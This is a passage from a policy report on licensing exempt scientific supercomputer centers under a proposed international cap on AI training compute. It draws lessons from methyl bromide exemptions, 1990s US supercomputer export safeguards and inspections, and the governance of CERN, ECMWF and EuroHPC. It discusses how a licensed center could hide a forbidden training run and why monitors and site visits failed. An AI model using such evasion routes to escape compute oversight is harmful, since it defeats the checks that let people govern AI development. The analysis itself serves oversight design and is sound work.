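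The rules pushed the amounts down. Countries had to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances, and the panel judged each request against the last approved amount, so an applicant had to explain why it still needed as much as before. A later decision from the Ozone Secretariat requires developed countries that reapply to show that they have research programs on alternatives. The total for developing countries still rose in 2016, when South Africa got its first exemption, and in 2023, when it got another after a year without one.

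But growers also had substitutes, such as other fumigants, steam, and trays of artificial growing medium. Where substitutes were hard to use, the exemptions stopped shrinking. Australia received about 30 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2023. Canada received exactly 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Part of the reason, TEAP explains, was that the island's government, worried about groundwater, accepted only mixtures containing methyl bromide for disinfecting soil. The island's own rules had therefore helped create the lack of alternatives that Canada cited in its applications. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting (Farms.com, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025), which removed the basis for the last exemption.

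Supercomputers are more like the strawberry nursery than the average farm, because a kilometer-scale climate model has no substitute that runs on sixteen chips. Scientists also want bigger machines every year, so an honest applicant could pass the "no feasible alternative" test at every renewal for decades. Requiring applicants to prove their need would still exclude work that fits on small clusters, but only a fixed limit on the amount of licensed compute would stop the exemption from growing.

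The people who profit from an exemption can also keep it going. TEAP records that US companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the whole US exemption of 9,553 tonnes for 2005. New production was supposed to be allowed only where existing stocks were insufficient, but the stocks were private property and not always available to the growers who needed them. Companies with thousands of tonnes to sell had an interest in keeping the gas legal. The staff of an exempt computing center would have a similar interest in renewal, as would the region that hosts it, the chip supplier, and every research group that has spent 18 months adapting its code to the machine.

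End dates help against this kind of pressure if the permission lapses when nobody acts. Methyl bromide exemptions lapsed, so a country that wanted more had to win a new decision. The two smallpox laboratories had the easier task of preventing a decision, and they have done so for more than two decades.

This difference is especially important because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes. If licenses had no end date, each country could protect its own machines forever by vetoing any revocation. Either could refuse to renew the other's licenses if they expired after a few years. Scientists might then lose a good machine in a quarrel about something else, but both governments would have a reason to keep their centers above suspicion.

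### A license for an imagined climate center

Suppose several countries want to run a climate center with 2,000 nodes of four chips each, or 8,000 H100-equivalents. It would be a third of JUPITER's size and deliver about half an exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision. The numbers here are invented, and the size allowed by a real license would depend on how quickly the machine could train a forbidden model. In the last column, "AI draft" means the draft by Scher and colleagues, and "inferred" marks terms without a direct precedent.

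| Clause | Main terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and size | One named machine at one address, with at most 8,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Inspectors hold the serial numbers and the network plan. | AI draft; chemical convention |
| Limits lifted | The cluster cap and the restrictions on interconnect speed. All limits on AI training stay in force. | Inferred |
| Fields and codes | Weather, climate and ocean simulation, using programs on a published list. New programs need approval, and 30 days' silence counts as approval. | Sister draft |
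| AI training | Weather and climate models only. The center reports any run above 10^21 FLOP and seeks approval above 10^22. | AI draft for the upper figure; lower figure inferred |
| Users | Named people on approved projects, from any country in the agreement. Nobody may resell or pass on computing time. | Chemical convention's ban on retransfer |
| Hours | 15 million node-hours a year: 12 million for research, 2 million for daily forecasts at reserved times, 1 million for testing code. | Inferred |
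| Upgrades | 180 days' notice. Old chips count toward the limit until inspectors certify their removal or destruction. | Chemical convention; AI draft |
| Reporting | A plan 90 days before each year begins, and accounts within 90 days of its end. | Chemical convention |
| Expiry | Five years. Renewal requires a new application and evidence that smaller clusters can't do the work. | Methyl bromide rules; length inferred |
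| Suspension and revocation | Inspectors may slow the network immediately. The council must confirm a suspension within 30 days, and only it can revoke the license. | Adapted from AI draft |
| Appeal | Three experts from uninvolved countries rule within 30 days. The suspension continues in the meantime. | Inferred |

The list of codes would cause daily problems, because climate modelers change their programs constantly and a license for one frozen version would be useless within a week. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem with AI training runs by approving a set of small modifications in advance and having the developer report them when they happen. A climate center could use the same approach. It might freely change the physics, the grid and the input data, but need permission to add a component that trains a neural network. The chemical convention also sensibly exempts small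 amounts: laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything. Short test runs could get similar treatment, though on a fast machine the exemption could cover only a very few minutes.

Because of that speed, the AI training clause needs its own lower threshold. Sixteen chips need about a week to reach the AI draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but the climate center, with 500 times as many, would reach it in 21 minutes. If the center had to report only runs above that threshold, it could do dozens of smaller ones a day without reporting them, and each might continue training the same model. The clause should therefore count all training of one model together, even if it is split into many jobs. With a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, a run of about two minutes on the full machine would trigger a report, so the center would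 need to automate its reporting.

The limit on hours does little to prevent forbidden training. Running nonstop, the machine would provide about 17.5 million node-hours a year, so the license leaves roughly 14 percent for maintenance and idle time. Under the same assumptions, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take 35 hours, or 70,000 node-hours. That is less than half a percent of the annual allowance and could easily go unnoticed in the idle time. The hours clause is useful mainly because it guarantees the forecasters their share and makes the center assign every job to a project, which gives inspectors records to compare with their own measurements. US safeguards plans for exported supercomputers relied on similar records.

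Because the limit is based on 16-bit speed, upgrading chips could slow down work that needs 64 bits. Suppose a new chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits but no faster at 64 bits. The limit of 8,000 H100-equivalents would then allow only 3,200 of the new chips, and the climate model would run at 40 percent of its former speed. Raising the limit to compensate would give the center 2.5 times as much capacity for AI training. It would probably be better to buy chips that are fast at 64 bits and slow at 16, if anyone makes them. Supply could also be a problem, because Scher and colleagues would let the council restrict the world's annual production of AI chips. Their proposal leaves room to replace aging chips and modestly expand approved applications, and the license should state that the center qualifies for this allowance.

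A one-year license, the term of most methyl bromide exemptions, would be too short for a machine that takes years to buy and install. A five-year license would cover about the working life of a supercomputer, but if renewal took as long as the methyl bromide rounds did, the center would have to apply for it in the second or third year. A planner could license the machine for five years and review the hours and the list of codes annually.

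Fairness to the center conflicts most with safety when its license is revoked. The AI draft allows chips to be switched off without proof of a violation, which would be harsh on a center whose forecasts are used to warn people about floods. The gentler sister draft, *If Anyone Builds It*, gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify, after which the council may order extra monitoring or make the country give up hardware. But the imagined center could finish the forbidden run in less than a third of those five days, so a hearing before any suspension would come too late.

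The imagined license therefore lets inspectors slow the network before they argue their case. Small forecast runs that fit on a few nodes could continue, while large simulations and large training runs would both stall. Slowing the network would be reversible, so after a mistaken suspension the scientists would lose some weeks of work but keep their machine. The 30-day limit comes from a provision that Scher and colleagues wrote for a different purpose, which lets the Director-General change the cluster threshold in an emergency for 30 days before the council has to approve the change. The limit would favor the United States and China, the only council members with vetoes, because either could end a suspension of its own center by waiting out the 30 days and then refusing to confirm it. A rule that members can't vote on their own machines would fix this, though it is hard to imagine either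 country accepting it.

### Would every state call its favored machine science?

Many license applicants would probably call their computers scientific, and many of them would be telling the truth. JUPITER runs climate models and trains AI, so "scientific computer" is an accurate description, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from it. An institution's scientific name doesn't guarantee that its work is purely scientific either. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are supposed to visit two sites of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre twice a year each. At one of them, in 2018, they detected a chemical listed in Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and six years later they still had no explanation that would let them close the matter.

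Governments also tend to request more than they need. According to figures collected by TEAP, seven parties with methyl bromide exemptions for 2005 used about 11,500 of the 16,000 tonnes they were allowed, or 72 percent. Some of the gap may be due to growers switching to alternatives sooner than expected, but it is large for a process that required proof of need for each crop.

Only 24 of the chemical convention's 193 parties have declared Schedule 1 facilities, which offers some reassurance. Few countries seem to want an exemption that brings frequent inspections and allows only a tonne of material. A supercomputer is much more attractive because it brings prestige, jobs and useful research, and perhaps a head start if the agreement collapses. If the same 24 countries each licensed a machine like the imagined climate center, together they would have 192,000 H100-equivalents, or about eight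 JUPITERs.

A limit on total exempt capacity worldwide would make the label matter less. A pool of 40,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would have room for five such centers, however many countries had a good scientific case. Applicants would then have a reason to challenge one another's claims. They had no such reason in the methyl bromide process, because a tonne approved for Japanese peppers didn't reduce anyone else's allowance. None of the AI drafts includes such a pool, so this is an inference from what went wrong elsewhere.

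Even a strict application process wouldn't screen out a state that was planning a breakout. Such a state would have good reason to run a climate center in full compliance for years, until it wanted the machine for something else. The license's size limit helps most here because it restricts what the machine can do, whatever the state intends.

A few countries would also be likely to take most of a pool. The United States received 60 percent of the methyl bromide approved for developed countries in 2005, although it had no veto. Under the council proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could approve each other's machines and leave little for anyone else. Smaller countries would want a limit on each country's share. They would also want a portion reserved for centers with several owners, since few of them have enough science of their own to fill an 8,000-chip machine.

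## How supercomputers were licensed for science from the 1980s to the 2000s

The closest precedent for an exemption license is the US system for licensing supercomputer exports. American companies built most of the world's fastest machines, which could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. The US government therefore reviewed each sale to a country it distrusted, and set conditions on who could use the machine and for what. It was trying to limit what people computed, which is much harder to observe than the amounts of material limited by the treaty exemptions for chemicals and viruses.

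### A Cray for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the summer monsoon. According to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1986), such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker computers took more than 150 hours, by which time over six of the ten days would have passed.

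American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the supercomputer for defense work against Pakistan, a US ally. They wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty, and the talks stalled for a year. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, but this gave it limited leverage because Washington and Tokyo had coordinated supercomputer export controls since 1984.

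India asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The two governments then signed an agreement in October 1987. In November 1987, a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that the smaller model met India's needs and used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The United States had therefore limited the machine's capacity but not its technology, much as the size clause of an exemption license would.

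The Cray went to India's center for medium-range weather forecasting in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that it was under direct US security until 1994 and that the United States blocked its use for space and nuclear research. They don't explain how US security fitted with India's refusal to accept American operators.

There is one public report of the access rules being enforced. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to do "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles (retold in Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). This suggests that the rules stopped some people who asked openly. But Auerbach heard about the report from Cray officials, who cited it to argue that the safeguards on another sale were good enough. We also can't tell from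 it whether anyone with a valid account ran forbidden work.

A sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore fell through. Cray built the $10 million machine, No. 1205, around 1990. US agencies argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By March 1993 the computer's technology was eleven years old and nobody else wanted it. It stood in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts.

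India spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy. India could use it for weapons work without anyone's permission, and had already sold machines to two research institutes in Russia. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, still thought refusing the sale had been right, because it had forced India to do the work itself.

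The Param was probably a poorer substitute than its speed suggests, at least for forecasting. An engineer who had helped move the weather center's program to it told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param project disputed his account. But India's main nuclear research center, which had also built its own parallel computer, was planning to buy a Cray in 1996 because it would have had to modify its own machines for some high-speed jobs. Because of the refusal, India seems to have gone some years without convenient computing, and the United States had no say over what the replacement was used for.

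### The promises a buyer signed

By the 1990s the United States had a standard form for these conditions, the Security Safeguard Plan. From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 needed no license, and countries in tier 4, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing. Licenses with safeguards mattered most for the roughly 50 countries in tier 3, which included China, India, Israel and Russia.

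A company that wanted to sell a powerful computer to one of these countries applied to the Commerce Department, other agencies reviewed the application, and the buyer signed a plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard text, in a version from after 2006. The buyer accepted these terms:

1. It may use the computer only for approved activities. Work on nuclear explosives, on chemical or biological weapons plants, and on missiles or drones that could deliver such weapons is forbidden.
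2. It may not re-export the computer or transfer it within the country without permission. It also needs permission for any upgrade, or any linking of machines, that raises the rated performance.
3. It keeps the computer in a secure building and runs software that admits only authorized people, limits their usage and logs what they do.
4. Security staff monitor the system around the clock, decide which users are acceptable, and change passwords at unpredictable intervals. They inspect programs as necessary and remove any that break the conditions.
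5. Nobody may run programs remotely unless the US government allows it. Nationals of six listed countries need US authorization for any access.
6. It keeps at least two years of usage records and immediately reports security breaches to the exporter.
7. It accepts physical inspections at short notice. Inspectors may analyze any program that has run on the machine, compare the logs with the approved uses, and check the users.

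The form defines "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, and doesn't count retrieving stored data. A weather center could therefore let anyone download its forecasts while tightly controlling who ran the model. An exempt center could use the same distinction to serve many more researchers than it admits as users.

The plan left most of the daily work to people at the site, who had to police their own colleagues. Its requirements were lighter for companies, since most commercial buyers only had to certify their end use.

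The requirement was still in force in August 2026. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules, anyone applying to export a high performance computer to a tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, had to include a plan signed by the end user. The rule also covered parts for upgrading computers already installed there. Treaty drafters could therefore take most of an exempt center's operating rules from a tested text, though the US government did much less than that text allowed.

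### What the inspectors checked

In January 1996 the US government relaxed its controls and left exporters to judge whether a customer was civilian. Licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress. Soon after the change, an IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

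Some buyers cited scientific uses for supercomputers they wanted for weapons work. Russia's atomic energy ministry said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modeling. Its minister later admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that a supercomputer would help "confirm the reliability" of the nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

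Congress responded with a law that took effect in November 1997. It covered computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a speed far below that of a modern phone. Exporters had to notify the government of each proposed sale to a tier 3 country, and agencies had ten days to object. The Commerce Department had to visit every such machine after delivery.

The advance review blocked some sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counts 938 proposed sales announced in about thirteen months, of which 828 went ahead without a license. Agencies required a license for 101, and only 16 of those got one. Some exporters then withdrew their applications and shipped computers rated just low enough to need no license.

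US companies exported 390 of these computers to tier 3 countries in the law's first year, which GAO calls fiscal 1998, but officials completed visits to check only 104 of them.

| Country | Computers exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
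| 14 others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounts for most of the gap. It refused all visits until June 1998, then accepted a narrow arrangement. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users* describes the terms. It is part of a report by the Cox Committee, a US House committee that investigated China's acquisition of American technology. China regarded American requests as non-binding, wanted its own ministry to do the checking, and allowed no check later than six months after a computer arrived. The committee called the terms "wholly inadequate". Britain, France and Germany also kept American inspectors out, but they did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results.

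All 104 completed checks were favorable. Another check, still under way, found that a distributor might have sold two computers to a military user. The favorable results mean little, because a check counted as favorable if an official saw the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license. Officials were also supposed to record the serial number, ask about remote access, and note whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site.

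GAO had concluded in 1998 that these visits confirmed where a computer was but not how it was used. Staff at US weapons laboratories told the auditors that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and the visiting officials had no special training in computers. Experts could have learned more by examining the machine's internal data, but that would have been costly and intrusive.

The Safeguard Plans gave officials the right to do much of this. Commerce officials told GAO, however, that they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and no longer read computer logs, though they might have in the past. They saw monitoring the plans as ultimately the exporter's job. But an exporter has little reason to look for violations at a customer's site, because if it found any, it would lose the customer and might be fined.

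In 1994, IBM installed a licensed computer at the Indian Institute of Science that ran at 1.4 billion operations per second. IBM upgraded it to 3.2 billion in March 1997 and to 5.8 billion in June, both times without a license, according to *Made in America* (1998), a Washington Post opinion piece republished by the Wisconsin Project. The piece calls this an apparent violation of the law because the institute did missile research and so didn't qualify for the exception IBM had claimed. IBM replied that it had no sign that the machine was used for anything but university research. US Customs opened an investigation in June 1998. An inspector who checked only the computer's location would have missed the upgrades, which quadrupled its speed.

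Officials caught another case by asking about the user instead of inspecting the site, which achieved more than the visits did elsewhere. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute in Beijing's Academy of Sciences system, but it was rerouted before delivery to an institute in Changsha that the reseller described as educational. An American official asked the embassy about the Changsha institute. China's trade ministry eventually replied that no such institute existed and that the buyer was a company with military ties. The computer was back in the United States by November 1997.

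### Why the thresholds kept moving

The 1996 relaxation relied on a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. They argued that a government can't control a computer once machines of its class are common. Tracking machines gets harder as companies sell more of them, especially if they are small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold through resellers. About two years after a model goes on sale, its first owners replace their machines, and the manufacturer no longer knows where the old ones go.

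Goodman and colleagues concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled, and that the same would be true of those of 7,000 by 1997. Many US military applications ran on computers of about 7,000 MTOPS or of 10,000 and above. By this reasoning, a threshold much below 7,000 would be unenforceable, and one much above it would give weapons designers the computers they needed. The government set the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 at 7,000.

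GAO found no empirical evidence in the study that these computers were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what control would cost. The study's estimates of the point at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 units to several thousand. It also didn't assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, although this was part of the assignment. The lead author replied that the government didn't have the data. When GAO examined the market in 1998, it found that tier 3 countries couldn't readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

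GAO was right about the evidence, but the forecast held up well. The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years. It was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, 12,300 in 1999 and 28,000 in August 2000. In January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

By then GAO itself had called the system "ineffective" in *Export Controls* (2000), because the rules applied to individual machines and anyone could link uncontrolled ones together. Engineers had used ordinary parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. In 1998 a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory took four days and $150,000 to build one rated at almost 38,000 MTOPS.

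These ratings exaggerate what a cluster could do for tightly coupled science. MTOPS depended mostly on processor speed and ignored how quickly data moved through the machine. The Cox Committee reports that government and industry experts who met in 1997 agreed that, on many problems, networked workstations could not compete with a well-designed supercomputer, however much they were reprogrammed. Los Alamos staff told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. A weather service would therefore have depended on licensed machines for longer than a buyer whose work could be split into separate jobs. In 2004 an expert panel agreed on a replacement for MTOPS, and the later version of the Safeguard Plan uses that replacement.

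The AI draft by Scher and colleagues avoids the simplest version of this mistake because it counts chips that work together as one cluster. But ordinary computers will get faster, as they did in the 1990s. The US government could raise its limit then, whereas an AI limit may have to fall as training methods improve. The inspectorate would then have to license a large share of the world's laboratories or stop enforcing the cap on small clusters. Inspectors could still keep track of the exempt centers, which are large and few, but laboratories would have little reason to seek an exemption if they could exceed the cap without one.

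### Safeguards inside the machine

Since visits revealed so little, some engineers wanted the computer to enforce its own license. The Cox Committee's chapter lists four technical safeguards that American developers were working on in 1994:

- A modified operating system would run only programs approved in advance. The developers had in mind buyers such as weather centers, oil companies, car makers and banks.
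- A sealed recorder, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, would write a permanent log that nobody could alter afterwards.
- "Meltdown" software would stop the computer from running unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times.
- Automated auditing tools would search huge activity logs for the few events that deserved a closer look.

The developers expected to start testing within two years. No one had shown that any of the four was at once cheap, sensitive enough to catch most illegal use, and hard for a determined opponent to evade. The auditing tools looked most promising, but the authorities doubted that buyers and sellers would adopt any of the four widely soon.

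The committee also summarizes a 1996 study by RAND, a research institute, on electronic tags that report where equipment is and perhaps what it is doing. The RAND researchers warned that every seller would have to take part, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged equipment. This is a problem for export controls, where suppliers compete, but it would be a much smaller problem under a treaty that required every exempt center to use the same equipment.

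Weather centers were a sensible first market for the restricted operating system because they run a few known programs every day, but it would suit research centers less well. "Meltdown" software resembles a license that lapses unless renewed, except that it would stop the machine even if the owner refused to cooperate. The inspectorate would have to supply the updates, because few countries would let an American manufacturer control whether they received flood warnings.

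### What changes when the licensors are bound too

The United States, as the exporter, set all of these rules for buyers abroad, and its strongest power by far was to refuse a sale. Once a computer had arrived, American officials could ask to see it, but the host country could refuse, as China did. An inspectorate would often be unable to block a sale, because an exempt center might use a computer that its host state already owned. Its leverage would have to come from licenses that expire and from control over replacement chips.

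A country that was refused a supercomputer could also legally build its own, as India did with the Param, and use it for anything it liked. Under a compute cap, the same project would be a violation for any country that had joined the agreement. A refusal would therefore be much more powerful, but it would also give the refused country a reason to leave the agreement, so the inspectorate would need to be more sparing with refusals than the Commerce Department had to be.

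A treaty would have far fewer sites to inspect than the Commerce Department did. The department had hundreds of machines to visit each year, and usually sent two agents on a trip of two or three weeks. A treaty could place resident inspectors who understand computers at every exempt center, even if there were two dozen, and so could avoid the failures that came from thin staffing and poor training. More funding would not remove restrictions like China's, which came from a government that didn't want foreigners looking.

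Computing also matters more to AI training than it did to nuclear weapons. According to GAO, a 1998 US Department of Energy study found that a supercomputer's value to a weapons program depended heavily on data from real nuclear tests, and that ordinary personal computers were enough for a simple first bomb. A missed diversion would therefore often have made little difference, whereas one at a machine like JUPITER could produce a forbidden model within a day. The visits of the 1990s would be far too slow to catch that in time, even if every one had taken place.

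The biggest change is that the countries writing the licenses would also be bound by them. The United States never offered to let Indian officials inspect its own supercomputers, and it was careless with a related rule at home. American weapons laboratories needed export licenses before they let some foreign researchers use their fastest computers. The Cox Committee found that Commerce officials could not recall a single application, and the laboratories didn't measure their machines in the units the rule used.

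Equal treatment might make inspections easier to accept. India called surprise visits an infringement of its sovereignty, but only India would have received them. It might have answered differently if Indian inspectors could have visited Los Alamos. This is a guess, and the refusals by Britain, France and Germany count against it, because they were US allies and still preferred to do the checking themselves. Self-inspection wouldn't work here, since a state planning a breakout can't be trusted to inspect its own machine. Staff from several countries who worked at the center every day would perhaps be less objectionable than visiting officials from a rival country, and they would also see more.

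## Who would own, run and share an international center

Staff from several countries would need a common employer, and the computer would need an owner that all the countries accepted. European governments have handled this in three ways. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was created by treaty. So was ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which also has to deliver forecasts every day. EuroHPC puts its supercomputers in national computing centers and shares out the time on them. None of the three was designed to prevent forbidden uses of a computer, so an exempt center could copy only parts of each.

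### CERN and its international staff

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to pure, fundamental research and work essential to it. The laboratory must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

CERN has legal personality in its members' territories, so it can hold property and sign contracts in its own name. Members pay according to national income, averaged over three years, but each has one vote. Most decisions require a simple majority, while new research programs require two-thirds of all members. A country can also choose which programs to join, and it pays only for those. An exempt center could use the same rule to let a country take part in climate modeling without paying for chemistry.

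CERN's staff rules are the part most worth copying. Its employees may not take instructions from any government, and its members promise not to try to influence them. The director-general serves a fixed term and needs the support of two-thirds of the members. An engineer who noticed a suspicious job at an exempt center would be better placed to report it under these rules than as an employee of the host state.

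CERN's convention leaves the host state's rights to separate agreements. Switzerland signed one with CERN in 1955, and France has one too because the site extends across the border. All three also signed the *Tripartite agreement* on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities. An exempt center could sign a similar agreement with its host state and the inspectorate, covering who may enter the building and who may switch off the machine.

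A member of CERN can withdraw by giving notice in one financial year and leaving at the end of the next. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. Two-thirds of the members can also expel a country that fails to meet its obligations. But CERN's convention has no special clause for a host state that withdraws, which would be a serious gap in the charter of an exempt center.

CERN has kept to its purpose for seven decades, helped by the fact that a particle accelerator has almost no use outside physics. A computing center would lack that advantage, because a supercomputer can switch from simulating ocean currents to training language models between one job and the next.

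### ECMWF and the daily forecast

ECMWF's main instrument is a supercomputer, so it resembles an exempt center more closely. Governments signed its convention in 1973. It has an international staff and more than twenty member states, which pay in proportion to national income. Each state has one vote in the council, but some major decisions also need the support of members who pay most of the budget. Members can leave by giving notice, as at CERN.

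The center produces its forecasts on a fixed timetable and sends them to its members' weather services. In recent years it has also set aside about a quarter of its computing capacity for the members' own work. Forecasts and research therefore share a machine without competing for the same hours. The imagined license reserves forecasting hours in the same way.

ECMWF also keeps its management and its computer in different countries. Its headquarters are in Reading, England, its supercomputer has been in Bologna, Italy, since 2022, and it has a third site in Bonn, Germany. Britain remained a member of ECMWF when it left the EU in 2020, because ECMWF isn't an EU body. Britain joined EuroHPC, which is an EU body, only in 2024.

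Even ECMWF, a weather center, now wants to train AI. In 2025 it began running a machine-learning forecast model alongside its physics-based one. This fits its purpose, but it suggests that the owners of a science-only center would ask for permission to train neural networks, either at the start or soon after.

### EuroHPC and its national hosts

The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member governments meet, gave EuroHPC its present form in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). EuroHPC is a legal entity with an office in Luxembourg and is set to run until December 31, 2033. Its members in 2021 were the EU, the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. Four other countries could join if they took part in certain EU programs.

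EuroHPC buys and owns the largest machines. The EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs, and the host country pays the rest, alone or with partners. Mid-range machines have joint owners, and the EU pays at most 35 percent. All of them must be in an EU country. A country that gets one of these machines must wait at least five years before it can compete to host the next generation, which helps spread them out.

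A national center such as Jülich operates the computer with its own engineers. EuroHPC's employees are EU staff, but few of the people who control the machine each day are EuroHPC employees. After five years or more, EuroHPC may transfer a large machine to its host, which pays the machine's remaining value. Transferring an exempt computer this way would be risky, because chips too old for a leading climate center could still train a forbidden model.

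The voting rules give a host more power than its formal share suggests. For decisions about buying and running a particular machine, the EU has half the votes, the contributing countries divide the other half according to what they pay, and a decision needs 75 percent. A host that pays 60 percent of the countries' part has 30 percent of all the votes, which leaves the others with 70 percent, too few to pass a decision. Any host that pays more than half of the countries' part can block a decision.

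A host could reasonably have a veto over the board's choice of cooling system, but a veto over suspending a machine for suspected AI training would be dangerous. An exempt center's owners should therefore have no vote on suspension, which the inspectorate would decide under the license.

EuroHPC also relies on courts and auditors that a wider group of countries would not share. EU law governs the hosting agreements, and disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice. Hosts must submit an audit report and data on computing time every January, and EU anti-fraud investigators can make on-the-spot checks. These controls are designed to catch misspent money, so an auditor could confirm that a climate project used a million node-hours without knowing whether it used them to model the climate. A center shared with China or the United States would lack a common court. CERN's members can take disputes to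 the International Court of Justice, but that would be far too slow for a disagreement about a running job.

| | CERN | ECMWF | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty organization | Treaty organization | EU body, until the end of 2033 |
| Machines | Its own accelerators, at its own laboratory | A supercomputer it runs itself, in Bologna | Wholly or partly its own, in national centers |
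| Funding | Members, by national income | Members, by national income | EU up to half, host countries most of the rest |
| Votes | One per country | One per country, with extra weight for large payers on some decisions | Half for the EU; on each machine, countries vote by payment |
| Host state | Rights set by separate agreements | Rights set by separate agreements | Its national center operates the machine, and it gets the hours the EU doesn't |
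| Staff | International, free of government instructions | International | EU staff in Luxembourg, host's staff at the machine |
| Leaving | End of the next financial year | By notice | Six months after notice |

The best starting point for an exempt center seems to be CERN's staff rules combined with ECMWF's reserved forecasting time. Copying EuroHPC would be cheaper and faster because the buildings and engineers already exist, but the people running the machine would answer to the host.

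### How EuroHPC divides the hours

The EU's share of a EuroHPC machine's hours matches its share of the total cost, and the host country and any countries that paid with it get the rest. JUPITER has roughly 6,000 nodes, which would provide about 53 million node-hours a year if it ran without stopping. If the EU pays half of the cost, it gets about 26 million of them. Companies may buy up to a fifth of the EU's share at market prices, which would be about 5 million node-hours, or a tenth of the machine's total.

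Researchers apply for the EU's share through the Extreme Scale, Regular and development calls. The AI Factories, centers that help companies and researchers develop AI, have calls with their own evaluation process (EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar*, 2026). Other scientists usually review proposals before EuroHPC awards time. Public researchers pay nothing but must share what they learn under open-science rules. Small companies working on their own inventions can also get free time, and they may keep their results private.

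Strategic projects such as Destination Earth can skip this competition, and so can emergencies and cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defense. EuroHPC's director must grant access for these when the EU asks. The Council of the EU wrote this exception into the same 2021 law that made civilian applications EuroHPC's focus. An exempt center could copy the emergency access, for example to simulate a spreading epidemic, but a defense exception would give its host a legal way to shut out inspectors when they were most needed.

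Users have to live or work in the EU or in a country associated with one of its research or digital programs. The board can admit others in "duly justified cases", taking the EU's interests into account. That exception would give little assurance of access to researchers with only a few exempt centers to choose from.

EuroHPC's rules on review, publication and outside users apply to the EU's share of the computing hours. The host country and its partners decide who gets the remaining hours, within the general limits on what the machine may be used for. An inspectorate that relied on EuroHPC's scientific review would therefore know little about the other half of the work.

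A different division of computing time would make an exempt center fairer and easier to monitor. The imagined climate center has 12 million node-hours a year for research. Suppose its owners put 60 percent, or 7.2 million, into one competition open to scientists from every country in the agreement, divide 30 percent according to what each owner paid, and reserve 10 percent for countries that own no part of a center. A host that paid half of the cost would have 1.8 million guaranteed hours instead of 6 million, and a small owner that paid 2 percent would have 72,000 instead of 240,000. Both could win more in the competition. These shares are invented, and a host might refuse to pay half of the cost for so few guaranteed hours. Under any division, the same panel should review every project, including those in the national shares.

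### From climate models to gigafactories

EuroHPC has changed its purpose quickly, openly and legally. The 2021 law set research and innovation as EuroHPC's main uses and mentioned AI as one technology among several, alongside climate research, medicine and industrial design.

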